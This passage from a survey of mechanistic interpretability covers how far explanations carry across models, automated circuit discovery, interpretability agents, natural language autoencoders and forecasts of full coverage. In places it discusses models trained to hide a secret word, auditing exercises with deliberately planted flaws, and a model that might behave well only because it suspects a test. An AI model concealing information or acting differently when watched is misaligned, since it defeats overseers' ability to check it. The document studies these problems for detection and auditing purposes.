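Individual neurons recur much less often. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting values. Over 100 million tokens, only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts in the other models that consistently activated on the same inputs. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation, so researchers who start with the clearest neurons may overestimate how much carries over from one model to another.

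A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), put the share at nearly 6% after 300,000 training steps and reported that ablating all the other neurons changed the model's predictions very little. That would mean nearly all the important neurons recur, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that even the largest Gemma 3 model needs more than a fifth of its neurons on each token.

Attention heads also vary between training runs. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained language models of 26 designs, most of them 50 times from different starting values. They compared each head with the head that had the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of another copy, and scored the similarity, with 1 being a perfect match. In an eight-layer model, the average score was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. A score of 0.70 is a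 worse match than it sounds, because attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads score above zero.

The scores fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and the middle layers diverged more in deeper models. In later layers, the unstable heads tended to matter more than their neighbours. These results are discouraging for anyone studying current models, which are deep and read long texts. However, weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small, made the heads considerably more alike, so developers can partly control how much recurs.

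Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was much more stable than the heads. Similarly, *Semantic Convergence* (2025) summarises earlier research which found that SAE features of different language models corresponded most closely in the middle layers, where the heads matched worst. Separately trained models may compute similar intermediate information in different ways. If so, descriptions of features would carry over to other models better than explanations of circuits. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that write code, also treats universality as several questions with different answers.

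Learned dictionaries now look somewhat more reproducible than when Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs for the same layer shared only 30% of their entries. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that an entry had, on average, about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Most entries recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. Those that rarely recurred were active less often, and many responded to fragments of words. Removing them did much less damage than removing the stable entries, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them.

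Larger dictionaries may also keep many of the features in smaller ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, report that about 70% of the features in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 features. Pairs of dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features. The study used embedding models, which turn text into vectors rather than generate text, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbots.

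Peng and colleagues tested the theory that dictionaries find features in order of how common they are in the training text. If so, the features that recur would mostly be the common ones, and a catalogue of them would give researchers little help with the rest.

### Does a model reuse its parts?

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, point out that if a model handled every task differently, a complete set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. They looked for reused components in GPT-2 Medium by comparing the names task, in which the model should say who received something, with a task about coloured objects. In the second task, the model reads about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and should say what colour the pencil is.

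Of the 32 attention heads in at least one of the two circuits, 25 (78%) were in both. In each circuit, some heads detect a repeated word, and this determines which word the mover heads copy. The colours circuit relies on heads that steer the mover heads towards the colour of the object in the question, instead of inhibition heads, which steer them away from a name.

The explanation of the first task also helped to improve the model's performance on the second. GPT-2 Medium chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time. Its three inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours, including the right one. When Merullo and colleagues made these heads and one negative mover head act as they do on the names task, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

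But the researchers had chosen the colours task because it seemed to need a similar method. A circuit for choosing a plausible year for the end of a war had 18 parts, of which three were also in the names circuit and four in the colours circuit. A circuit for recalling capital cities shared four of its 16 parts with both. In larger models, even the two similar tasks had fewer heads in common. Of the ten most important heads for each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none were the same in GPT-2 XL, although many of them did the same jobs. Someone who understood mover heads would know what to look for in GPT-2 XL, but would have to find and test each head again.

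Overlap doesn't guarantee that an explanation transfers, either. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of circuits for different versions of the same task. It used 32 versions of four tasks, including the names task. Each circuit also worked on the other version in only 43 of 136 pairs. Pairs that failed in both directions typically still shared 45% of their most important connections, compared with 54% for pairs that worked in both. An overlap such as 78% is therefore weak evidence that one explanation covers two tasks.

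Some differences between circuits may come from the search rather than the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) searched for circuits on five kinds of input, running each search three times. In three Pythia models, 87–89% of the connections specific to one kind of input appeared in only one of the three searches. Most of the connections common to all five kinds appeared every time. On their own, these common connections gave the right token 72–107% of the probability that the full circuits gave it. A single mechanism could therefore cover all five kinds of input, even though the circuits looked different. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that reuse does occur, but that researchers should not presume either reuse or its failure in a new setting.

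### Do descriptions carry over to the next model?

If a new model is mostly like an earlier one, researchers could save effort by explaining only the differences, an approach called model diffing. Since 2024 they have often used crosscoders for this. A crosscoder is similar to an SAE but learns from the activations of two models at once, so each dictionary entry has a direction in both models. Researchers can then take a description written for an entry in one model and check it against the matching direction in the other.

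Researchers first used model diffing to compare models with their own further-trained versions. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extended the method to models with different architectures, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. They used a crosscoder to translate a direction that makes Llama flatter its users into one that had much the same effect on Qwen. They also found features that only one model seemed to have, such as one in Qwen that controls whether its answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

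Crosscoders tend to overstate how much two models share. A dictionary entry that helps reconstruct both models reduces the total error more than one that helps with a single model, so training favours shared entries. In tests on artificial data with known features, crosscoders learned the shared features before those exclusive to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken found more of the exclusive features by reserving part of the dictionary for each model, but this usually produced more false alarms. Someone checking a new model for new behaviour would most want the features that ordinary crosscoders tend to miss.

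A dictionary can also serve more than two models. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary for four models from different developers, each with about a billion weights. It explained 80% of the variance in their activations on average, compared with 83% for separate SAEs. The researchers then attached a newer model, Qwen3.5-2B, without changing the dictionary, and the reconstructions explained 97% as much variance as those of an SAE trained for that model alone.

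The descriptions were less complete. When Ognev and colleagues wrote one description for each shared entry and tested it on each model, only 10.6% of the results passed their threshold for clarity. Separate SAEs did no better, at 4–10%. Descriptions that passed in at least one model usually remained fairly clear in the others, but an entry's effects on the output were only moderately similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.48.

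*Atlas-Alignment* (2025) argues that one well-labelled dictionary could make many models more transparent with little extra work. That seems realistic for checking whether a new model represents a topic, but researchers would still have to run new experiments to learn what the model does with it.

### Common mechanisms first, rare ones later

The main argument for diminishing returns comes from a theory of how language models improve. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a single fact or a skill such as continuing a numbered list. Larger models learn more quanta, starting with those that are useful most often. The theory assumes that use falls off in a regular way:

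*frequency of the k-th most used quantum ∝ k^(−(1 + a))*

A model that has learned the first n quanta still makes errors wherever it needs one of the others. Adding up the frequencies of all the others gives

*loss above the floor ∝ n^(−a)*

This would explain why loss falls smoothly as models grow, even if they learn each skill suddenly. Across six Pythia models, loss fell as a power law in the number of weights, with an exponent of 0.083. If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, a is also about 0.083.

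Michaud and colleagues tried to check this more directly. They took 10,000 tokens that a very small Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by the weights each prediction was most sensitive to, since predictions that rely on the same mechanism should be sensitive to the same weights. Many of the groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of 1.24, which implies a is 0.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with 0.083 but also with 0.4.

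The theory may be wrong. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns comes in separate units, which they call quanta. On most tokens, predictions improved at several model sizes rather than just one, so if quanta exist, most tokens depend on more than one. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training.

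A skill that looks like a single mechanism can consist of many, as arithmetic shows. The small transformers that learned clock addition used one method for every sum. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 3 8B does ordinary arithmetic with what they call a "bag of heuristics". For each of the four basic operations, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 1.5% of the neurons in those layers, were enough for the model to get most answers right.

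Each of these neurons follows a narrow rule. One is active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. On "226 − 68 =", it slightly raises the score of 158, and so do neurons with other rules, such as one that is active when the first number is even. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were not important for any other operation.

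Explaining thousands of rules doesn't necessarily take thousands of separate investigations, because the first explanations can make later ones much easier. Once Nikankin and colleagues had defined a few kinds of rule, a program matched 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation to at least one kind.

Explaining how the rules combine was harder. When the researchers switched off every neuron that followed one kind of rule, accuracy on the problems that rule covers fell by an average of only 29 percentage points, from 95%. Other rules made up for the loss, and some neurons had not responded to all the problems their rule covers. On the problems the model got wrong, the rules' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker, though there was no shortage of relevant rules. Predicting a mistake would therefore require knowing the strength of many rules.

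### An illustration of the returns

The formula for loss can also describe the work of explaining a network. The following is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that researchers explain a network's mechanisms in order of how often it uses them, that each takes the same effort, and that the remainder is the share of all uses that involve an unexplained mechanism. If the frequencies follow the formula above, then

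*remainder after n explanations ∝ n^(−a)*

To halve the remainder, researchers need 2^(1/a) times as many explanations. That is twice as many if a is 1, but 1,024 times as many if a is 0.1. The last column assumes that the total number of explanations grows tenfold every year:

| Exponent a | Remainder after 1,000 explanations | Explanations needed to halve it | Time to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
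| 0.083 (from Pythia's loss) | 54% | 4,200 times as many | 3.6 years |
| 0.1 | 47% | 1,024 times as many | 3.0 years |
| 0.24 (from groups of tokens) | 17% | 18 times as many | 1.3 years |
| 1 | 0.06% | twice as many | 0.3 years |

If output grows at a constant rate, each halving of the remainder takes as long as the one before. With tenfold growth each year and an a of 0.1, the remainder halves about every three years. This pace depends entirely on the growth in output, because the average explanation in each three-year period removes only 1/2,048 as much of the remainder as the average one in the period before. If output stayed at its latest yearly level, the next halving would take more than a thousand years. Even with tenfold yearly growth, going from a remainder of 50% to 1% would take 17 years, compared with 1.7 years if a is 1.

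The formula assumes an endless list of mechanisms, but a real network has learned a finite number, which makes the work easier than the formula predicts. If the network had a billion mechanisms and a were 0.1, halving what remained after the first 1,000 explanations would take about 109 times as many explanations, not 1,024 times, and each later halving would multiply the total by less. Nobody knows how many mechanisms a large model has, or whether they can be counted.

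Other simplifications make the work look easier than it is. Most tokens probably depend on several mechanisms. If a token depends on ten, and researchers have explained 90% of all uses of mechanisms, they can account for all ten on only about 35% of such tokens, assuming the gaps are independent.

Interactions between mechanisms add to the work. If researchers had to check every pair, halving the remainder would take four times the effort when a is 1 and about a million times when a is 0.1. The actual effort probably lies between these figures and those implied by the table.

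Reusing explanations between models matters little if output grows tenfold a year. For a company that replaces its model every year, all the explanations from earlier years would amount to only about 11% of this year's, so starting again would lose little. If output stayed constant, ten years of earlier work would amount to ten times this year's, and reuse would matter a great deal. Reusing methods, such as the program that sorted arithmetic neurons, is more valuable when output is growing, because it contributes to that growth.

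Weighting mechanisms by how often the network uses them may also be wrong for safety. If a is 1 and the network has a million mechanisms, explaining the 1,000 most common covers more than 99.9% of uses but only 0.1% of the mechanisms. A dangerous mechanism that the network rarely uses would probably remain unexplained, unless researchers looked for it first with prompts meant to trigger it.

### What the published data can settle

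The exponent a has the largest effect on the forecast, and the evidence leaves it very uncertain. The grouping experiment allows values from 0.04 to 0.44, so halving the remainder could take anywhere from five times to more than 30 million times as many explanations. The loss curves suggest a value near the lower end, but they measure how models learn, and the effort of explaining a mechanism may not depend on its frequency in the same way. Rare mechanisms might be harder to explain because researchers have few examples of them, or easier because they are narrow.

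Published SAE curves show how reconstruction improves as dictionaries grow, and neuron counts show how many parts larger models use. Neither shows how many explanations people have written and tested. To estimate the exponent directly, researchers would need to explain one network step by step and, after each step, publish how much remained unexplained and how many hours and how much compute they had used.

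The evidence on reuse is also incomplete. Researchers have measured how many heads, neurons and dictionary entries recur, mostly in small models, but they have not published what share of the tested explanations of one deployed model still pass the same tests in its successor. There is also no good estimate of how much dangerous behaviour depends on rare mechanisms. The tenfold growth rate is an assumption, and whether anything like it is possible depends mainly on how much of the work AI can do.

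## How much of the explaining can AI do?

Explaining a behaviour means finding the parts of the network that produce it, describing each part, proposing how the parts work together, and testing the proposal. Explaining a whole network also means combining many such explanations. By late 2026, software could do the first two steps cheaply and on a large scale. AI agents could propose mechanisms and run experiments on them, but they made enough mistakes in testing that people still had to check the results. Published systems had barely begun to combine explanations.

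### Finding the parts

Researchers have automated much of the search for circuits but still do most of the explaining by hand, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026). ACDC, a search method from 2023, tests one connection at a time by replacing its value with the value from a contrasting prompt, and deletes the connection if the output hardly changes. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections between its components, so a search takes tens of thousands of runs.

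A faster method, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates the effect of each replacement without making it:

*estimated effect = (replacement value − original value) × slope*

The slope measures how quickly the output changes when the value starts to change. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the slopes for all connections at once.

EAP's estimate can be badly wrong when the change is large. Suppose the input to a ReLU is −1 and the replacement is 3. The output rises from 0 to 3, but the slope at −1 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the slope at several points between the two values. Here the slope is 1 for three-quarters of the distance, so the average is 0.75. Multiplying that by the change in input, 4, gives the correct estimate of 3.

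*CircuitLasso* instead infers connections from recorded activations. According to *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), the computation it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of places in the network it examines, so whether it needs less than EAP-IG depends on how many places the researcher includes. This step is now largely computational, although a search can still return a circuit that misses most of the model's errors, as several did on the names task.

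### Why no search can promise the smallest circuit

No computer can test every subset of a large network's parts, and there is a limit to how much a cleverer search can help. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that, for networks made of MLP layers, finding the smallest circuit that preserves the output is NP-hard, even for a single input. This means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. The problem is harder still if the circuit must work on all inputs. Many versions stay hard even when the network has few layers, or when a circuit close to the smallest is acceptable.

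The proof applies to any search method, so a more capable AI could not get around it. But it concerns the worst case. Some networks are extremely hard to search, and the proof doesn't establish whether trained language models are among them. Training might produce networks regular enough to be much easier to search.

A weaker goal is easy to reach. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit quasi-minimal if it preserves the behaviour and contains at least one part it can't do without. To find one, a researcher can put the parts in any order and delete them from the front. The full network has the behaviour and deleting every part removes it, so at some point a single deletion must destroy it. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about ten tests for a network with 1,000 parts.

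A quasi-minimal circuit may contain hundreds of parts that don't contribute to the behaviour, and somebody would have to explain or remove them. Practical searches like ACDC fall somewhere between finding a quasi-minimal circuit and finding the smallest one. They can find useful circuits, but failing to find a smaller one doesn't prove that none exists. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents searches with provable guarantees, though exhaustive search for the smallest circuit quickly becomes impractical there too.

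This limit is probably less serious for coverage than it sounds. Understanding a behaviour doesn't require the smallest possible circuit, and one twice that size might be almost as useful. The limit matters more for claims that a part plays no role, since many different circuits can fit the same behaviour.

### Describing the parts

OpenAI's first automated neuron descriptions in 2023 scored poorly. A year later the research lab Transluce released descriptions of every MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. Its system wrote several candidates for each neuron and kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activations. More recent systems can work without example texts. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) inserts an SAE feature's direction into a language model and has the model complete the phrase "The target concept is:". Tigges and colleagues used agents that experimented on each neuron before describing it.

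Software can also group similar features in an attribution graph, which can take a researcher one to two hours. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to describe each feature from five example texts and the words the feature promotes, and then to sort the descriptions into groups. A graph with 40 to 80 features cost about $0.05, and one with about 585 features cost about $0.60.

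That is roughly a tenth of a cent per feature. At the same rate, describing the 1.3 million MLP neurons of the largest Gemma 3 model would cost about $1,300, so money is no longer an obstacle to giving every part some description.

Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions like the familiar one about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the system found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. Suppressing these groups made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

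They also compared the automated groups with human ones on 15 graphs. Given a group's description and ten features, a language model picked the feature that belonged to the group 81% of the time for the automated groups and 67% for the human ones, where guessing would give 10%. But the comparison favours the automated system because it forms its groups from descriptions alone. A person might group two features because they do the same job in the graph, even if their descriptions differ. The system doesn't use information about where features are in the network or how they influence one another. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the known mechanism.

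*ADAG* (2026) groups neurons by their connections in the graph instead, and automates every step from tracing the graph to describing the groups. With either system, someone still has to interpret the graph. Patel and colleagues had theirs annotate 1,000 graphs for Wikipedia sentences, which at their prices would cost around $50. A second model chose the ten most promising, and the researchers found two of them interesting. In one, the model being studied completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. The model's longer continuations named a fork of a river, so it may have been planning ahead.

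### Agents that run their own experiments

Khan and colleagues tested whether AI agents can explain a circuit once somebody has found it. They used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, so they knew what each part should do. For example, one network takes a series of letters and outputs the fraction so far that were "x". Its first MLP detects each "x", and an attention head averages the results.

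Their system, HyVE, observes a component, proposes what it does, and writes and runs code to test the proposal. If the test fails, it tries again, up to three times. The results depended on the language model behind it:

| Model | Right type of role | Right overall task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% |

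The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look. There were only five types of role, and an agent that always chose the most common one would be right 44% of the time. When judges scored the written descriptions instead, the best system got 0.59 out of 1. The circuits also had only about two components on average.

The agents were good at proposing mechanisms but weaker at testing them. In a sample that people checked, nearly all the proposals from these three models followed from the agents' own observations. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but almost half of its code failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote reliable code but often tested only part of its proposal. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing step, the share of tasks that Claude identified correctly fell from 75% to 65%.

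Without a prescribed procedure, an agent may not test its explanation. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. In only 15 cases did it change something inside the network to check its explanation. In four others, it worked out an answer from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. It still identified the task as often as HyVE did, so a correct answer is poor evidence that an agent has examined the mechanism.

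They also tried HyVE on a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Human raters judged eight of Claude's ten component descriptions correct and two partly correct. Gemini got one right and seven wrong, mostly because it mistook signals that correlated with the answer for causes of it.

Agents made similar mistakes when they searched a dictionary. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, asked ten agents to find the SAE entry that best represents a given concept, such as Portuguese text, among the 131,072 entries for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The agents could write texts and see which entries were active on them. The researchers then tested whether each chosen entry was active on the right texts and whether strengthening it steered the model's output towards the concept:

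*steering score = 100 × (relevance with the entry strengthened − relevance without it) / 4*

Relevance is a rating from 0 to 4. The researchers subtracted the rating they got from leaving the model alone, or the rating from strengthening a random direction if that was higher. At separating the right texts from the wrong ones, the best agents scored 93 points, nearly matching the 99 scored by the entries that experts had chosen. On steering, the best agent scored 31 and the expert-chosen entries scored 58.

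Some agents designed good experiments and then misread the results. Claude Opus 5 was looking for an entry for Portuguese, so it wrote the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English. It then submitted an entry that was more active on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). The same model did better when it looked for an entry for cats. It noticed that one candidate was also active on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", and rejected it because it detected the letters "cat" rather than the animal.

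The overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the models' general ability, so agents built on better models will probably do better. Developers have already replaced many of the tested models, so the figures are best read as a lower limit on what agents could do at the end of 2026.

### How to tell whether an agent has found anything

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a more ambitious agent, with a library of 32 interpretability methods and a database of about 13,000 studies. They asked it to test claims from 16 recent papers without giving it the papers or their code. Human experts scored its work at 83% for experimental design and 92% for execution, about 9 to 13 points above Claude Code. These scores measure the quality of the agent's work, not the share of claims it judged correctly. Its average score on claims about safety was only 67%.

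Mechanist also investigated new questions. It identified an attention head in Pythia-1B that the model uses to report what a person believes. Switching off the head reduced accuracy on questions about beliefs from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on questions about the facts themselves was still 71%. Mechanist can run without supervision, but its developers recommend that people set the goals and judge the results.

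Comparing AI agents' explanations with published ones is less informative than it seems. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 explained the components of six circuits that researchers had already analysed. It used an average of 14 tool calls per component, and its explanations often agreed with the researchers'. But a simpler system, in which the same model answered straight away from a fixed set of results, did about as well.

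One reason is that Claude already knew some of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the circuit for the names task, it listed the heads and their roles from memory. Its accuracy fell sharply when they replaced most of each experimental result with noise, so it was also using the experiments. With less noise its accuracy barely changed, which could mean either that Claude could still interpret the noisy results or that it was relying on memory.

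The human explanations weren't always right, either. Researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to that token only 42% of the time.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need a human answer to compare against. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. On all five tasks they tried, the experts' groupings of heads scored higher than the agent's did on average, and the agent's scored higher than random ones. The test can show that heads belong together, but not whether the description of what they do is correct.

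Agents can also check research by people. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that examines an interpretability paper together with its code and data. It agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and found 51 problems they had missed. Checking another researcher's experiment may be easier to automate than designing a decisive one, because the checker starts with a definite claim and the evidence for it.

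### Turning activations into sentences

An activation verbalizer is a language model that reads another model's activation and describes it in ordinary language. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, learns to do this without anyone supplying correct descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes its two parts:

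1. The verbalizer is a copy of the model under study. It receives a prompt in which the activation takes the place of a word's vector, and writes a description.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.

Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions:

*reward = −(average squared difference between the original and reconstructed activations)*

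An SAE can only use the entries in its dictionary, whereas an NLA can describe anything that language can express. But the reward doesn't require the description to be true, only that the reconstructor can use it to produce the right activation, much as a phone number picks out one person without describing them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear probes on the same activations were still better at classifying them.

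A verbalizer's description can also be a guess. Before the main training, the verbalizer is trained on summaries, written by Claude, of the text that led to each activation. It may therefore infer roughly what the text said and add details that usually go with such text. The description could be correct and still reveal nothing beyond what a person would learn by reading the prompt.

To rule this out, researchers look for information that the text doesn't state. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by people with nine native languages. Qwen3-8B has to name the writer's native language from either the essay or only the descriptions of a few activations, with the question worded in 32 ways. If the descriptions led to better answers, they would contain information missing from the answers the model gives when it reads the essay.

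Other tests use models trained to conceal something. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers to 12 models given extra training to hint at a word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions, although the verbalizers had learned only from the models as they were before that training. This is useful to an auditor, who can read descriptions at many positions. But the hints are in the text, so a good guesser might also have found the word from the text alone.

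Subtracting the original model's activation from the altered model's should remove much of what the text contributes to both. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used NLAs to describe these differences and recovered the secret word for most of the models they tried. This is better evidence that the word came from the activations.

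Even an accurate description covers only what an activation contains at one point in the calculation. It doesn't show how earlier layers produced that content or whether later layers use it, so an NLA can suggest what to investigate but can't replace a circuit. It is also unclear how much such tools help automated research. Barez and colleagues report that activation oracles, verbalizers that answer questions about an activation, gave agents no clear gains.

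### Must a person understand the explanation?

All these methods are meant to produce explanations a person can read. ARC, the group behind *AlgZoo*, has dropped that requirement. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) expect neural networks to contain structures far too complicated for people to understand fully. They want an explanation that an algorithm can use to estimate how a network behaves, even if the explanation is as large as the network and just as hard to read.

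The quantity they most want to estimate is the probability that a model does something catastrophic. The obvious method is to run the model on random inputs and count, but this needs a great many runs:

*runs needed ≈ variance of the output / (acceptable error)²*

Halving the error takes four times as many runs, and a very rare catastrophe may never occur in the sample at all.

In an example from Neyman and colleagues, a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is one in 10^18. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each condition's probability separately with about three million runs in total, while someone who doesn't would need about 10^18 runs.

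The difficulty is knowing whether the conditions are independent. If one unusual prompt triggered all three, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Three million runs would be unlikely to reveal the mistake, because the prompt might appear only a few times or not at all. The explanation therefore has to use the network's weights to show that the conditions are independent.

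ARC's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) states the average-case version, which is that for any architecture and required precision, some estimator that works from the network's structure does at least as well as sampling with the same compute, on average over random networks of that architecture. Such an estimator must never rely on the assumption that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, either for the whole network or for any part of it. Winer acknowledges that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", its term for such estimators.

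ARC has an algorithm that uses an MLP's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs, and it beats sampling when the weights are random. Neyman and colleagues also report progress on trained MLPs with two layers. This is still far from a language model, whose weights have structure from training that the estimator must be given. ARC plans to detect this structure as it forms during training and pass it to the estimator as "advice", but Winer says ARC still needs the tools to do this. The network with 432 weights in *AlgZoo* remains a test of whether estimators can match sampling on a trained network.

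An estimator also needs two things that have little to do with explaining the network. The first is a description of the inputs the model will receive, which for a public chatbot exists only as a huge collection of examples. The second is a precise definition of good behaviour.

Whether people need to understand an explanation depends on what it is for. A company that wants to keep the probability of a defined failure low could rely on a trustworthy estimator of that probability. People would then need to understand why the estimator works, but not every explanation it uses. A researcher who wants to notice problems that nobody has defined still needs explanations they can understand. By ARC's standard, coverage of a network's behaviour could in principle be complete even if nobody understood most of its parts.

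### The step that limits coverage

For explanations that people can read, the lack of reliable tests now limits coverage more than the difficulty of finding or describing parts. Suppose an agent describes each part of a circuit correctly 80% of the time, about as often as Claude did on the addition circuit, and its errors are independent. It would describe every part of a ten-part circuit correctly only about 11% of the time. If a test caught 90% of the wrong descriptions and never rejected a right one, and the agent redid each rejected description until it passed, about 98% of the accepted descriptions would be correct. About 78% of ten-part circuits would then have every part described correctly.

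Improving the tests therefore increases coverage more than making descriptions easier to produce. If AI increased the number of descriptions tenfold every year, as in the earlier illustration of growth, but their reliability stayed the same, researchers would mostly accumulate explanations they couldn't safely combine. Good tests are also harder to make for rare behaviour, because an agent first has to find inputs that trigger it.

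The next limit would be combining the explanations. HyVE explained components one at a time in circuits that averaged two components, and the largest circuit in the study by Haklay and colleagues had 64 attention heads. A language model has thousands of heads and often more than a million neurons, which take part in many behaviours at once. Even if an agent tested every description correctly, its tests might not show what happens when two of those behaviours interfere.

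## What do researchers forecast, and on what grounds?

Few researchers have predicted a date for full coverage. The best-known optimistic forecast is for an easier goal, a reliable way to check a model for problems. In the best-known case of researchers giving up on full coverage, the team still studies the insides of models. The forecast and the team's decision could both turn out to be right.

### A scanner for AI

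Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the optimistic forecast in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He wrote that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years, interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. He compared this to an MRI scan.

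This kind of scan would not need full coverage. Amodei wants a check that is likely to find a wide range of faults, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. An explanation could leave out most of what a model knows about geography and still be good enough.

His main evidence is how fast the field had progressed. A year earlier, he writes, researchers couldn't identify millions of concepts inside a model or trace its steps, and now they could. Anthropic had also run an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams looked for it. Several found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

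Amodei counts over 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet and thinks even a small model may have a billion or more, which would put the share found at about 3%. If he counted every entry in the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, including the inactive ones, the share is nearer 1%. He also expects a model to contain millions of circuits, and researchers had found a small number of them by hand.

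"By 2027" could mean the start or the end of the year. If it means the start, the deadline is less than a month away as of December 2026, and published results are well short of the goal. They show that looking inside a model can help an auditor, but not that it reliably finds most problems. The goal is also hard to test, because researchers can measure how many planted flaws a method finds, but nobody has a list of the flaws that training produced by accident.

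Amodei's longer forecast, of 5 to 10 years, would look doubtful if detection rates for planted flaws stopped improving as models grew, or if models that passed a scan kept turning out to have serious faults. He worried that the field might not have that long, because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

### Simpler circuits and stricter tests

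Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, defends the more ambitious goal of fully understanding networks. He gives no date for reaching it and accepts that it might not be possible.

Gao bases his case on a trend toward smaller circuits. The 2022 circuit for the names task contained 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels (the separate numbers a head works with), for a total of more than 1,600 channels, and it left the MLPs unexplained. In the weight-sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons were enough for behaviours that Gao considers roughly as complex. The newer test is also slightly harder because it replaces everything outside the circuit with its average over all kinds of training text. The older test used an average over similar sentences, which gave the circuit more help.

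Gao wants full explanations for two reasons. First, different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so a model that behaves well because it is honest may look just like one that behaves well because it suspects a test. Second, future AI systems may differ a lot from current ones, and a safety method is more likely to keep working if researchers know why it works.

Gao also thinks researchers can measure their progress well. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests so far, so researchers use weaker tests and try to move towards the strict ones. This leaves plenty of room to measure improvement, but a high published score may only mean that the test was easy. He admits that researchers have little incentive to switch to a test that makes their results look no better than older ones.

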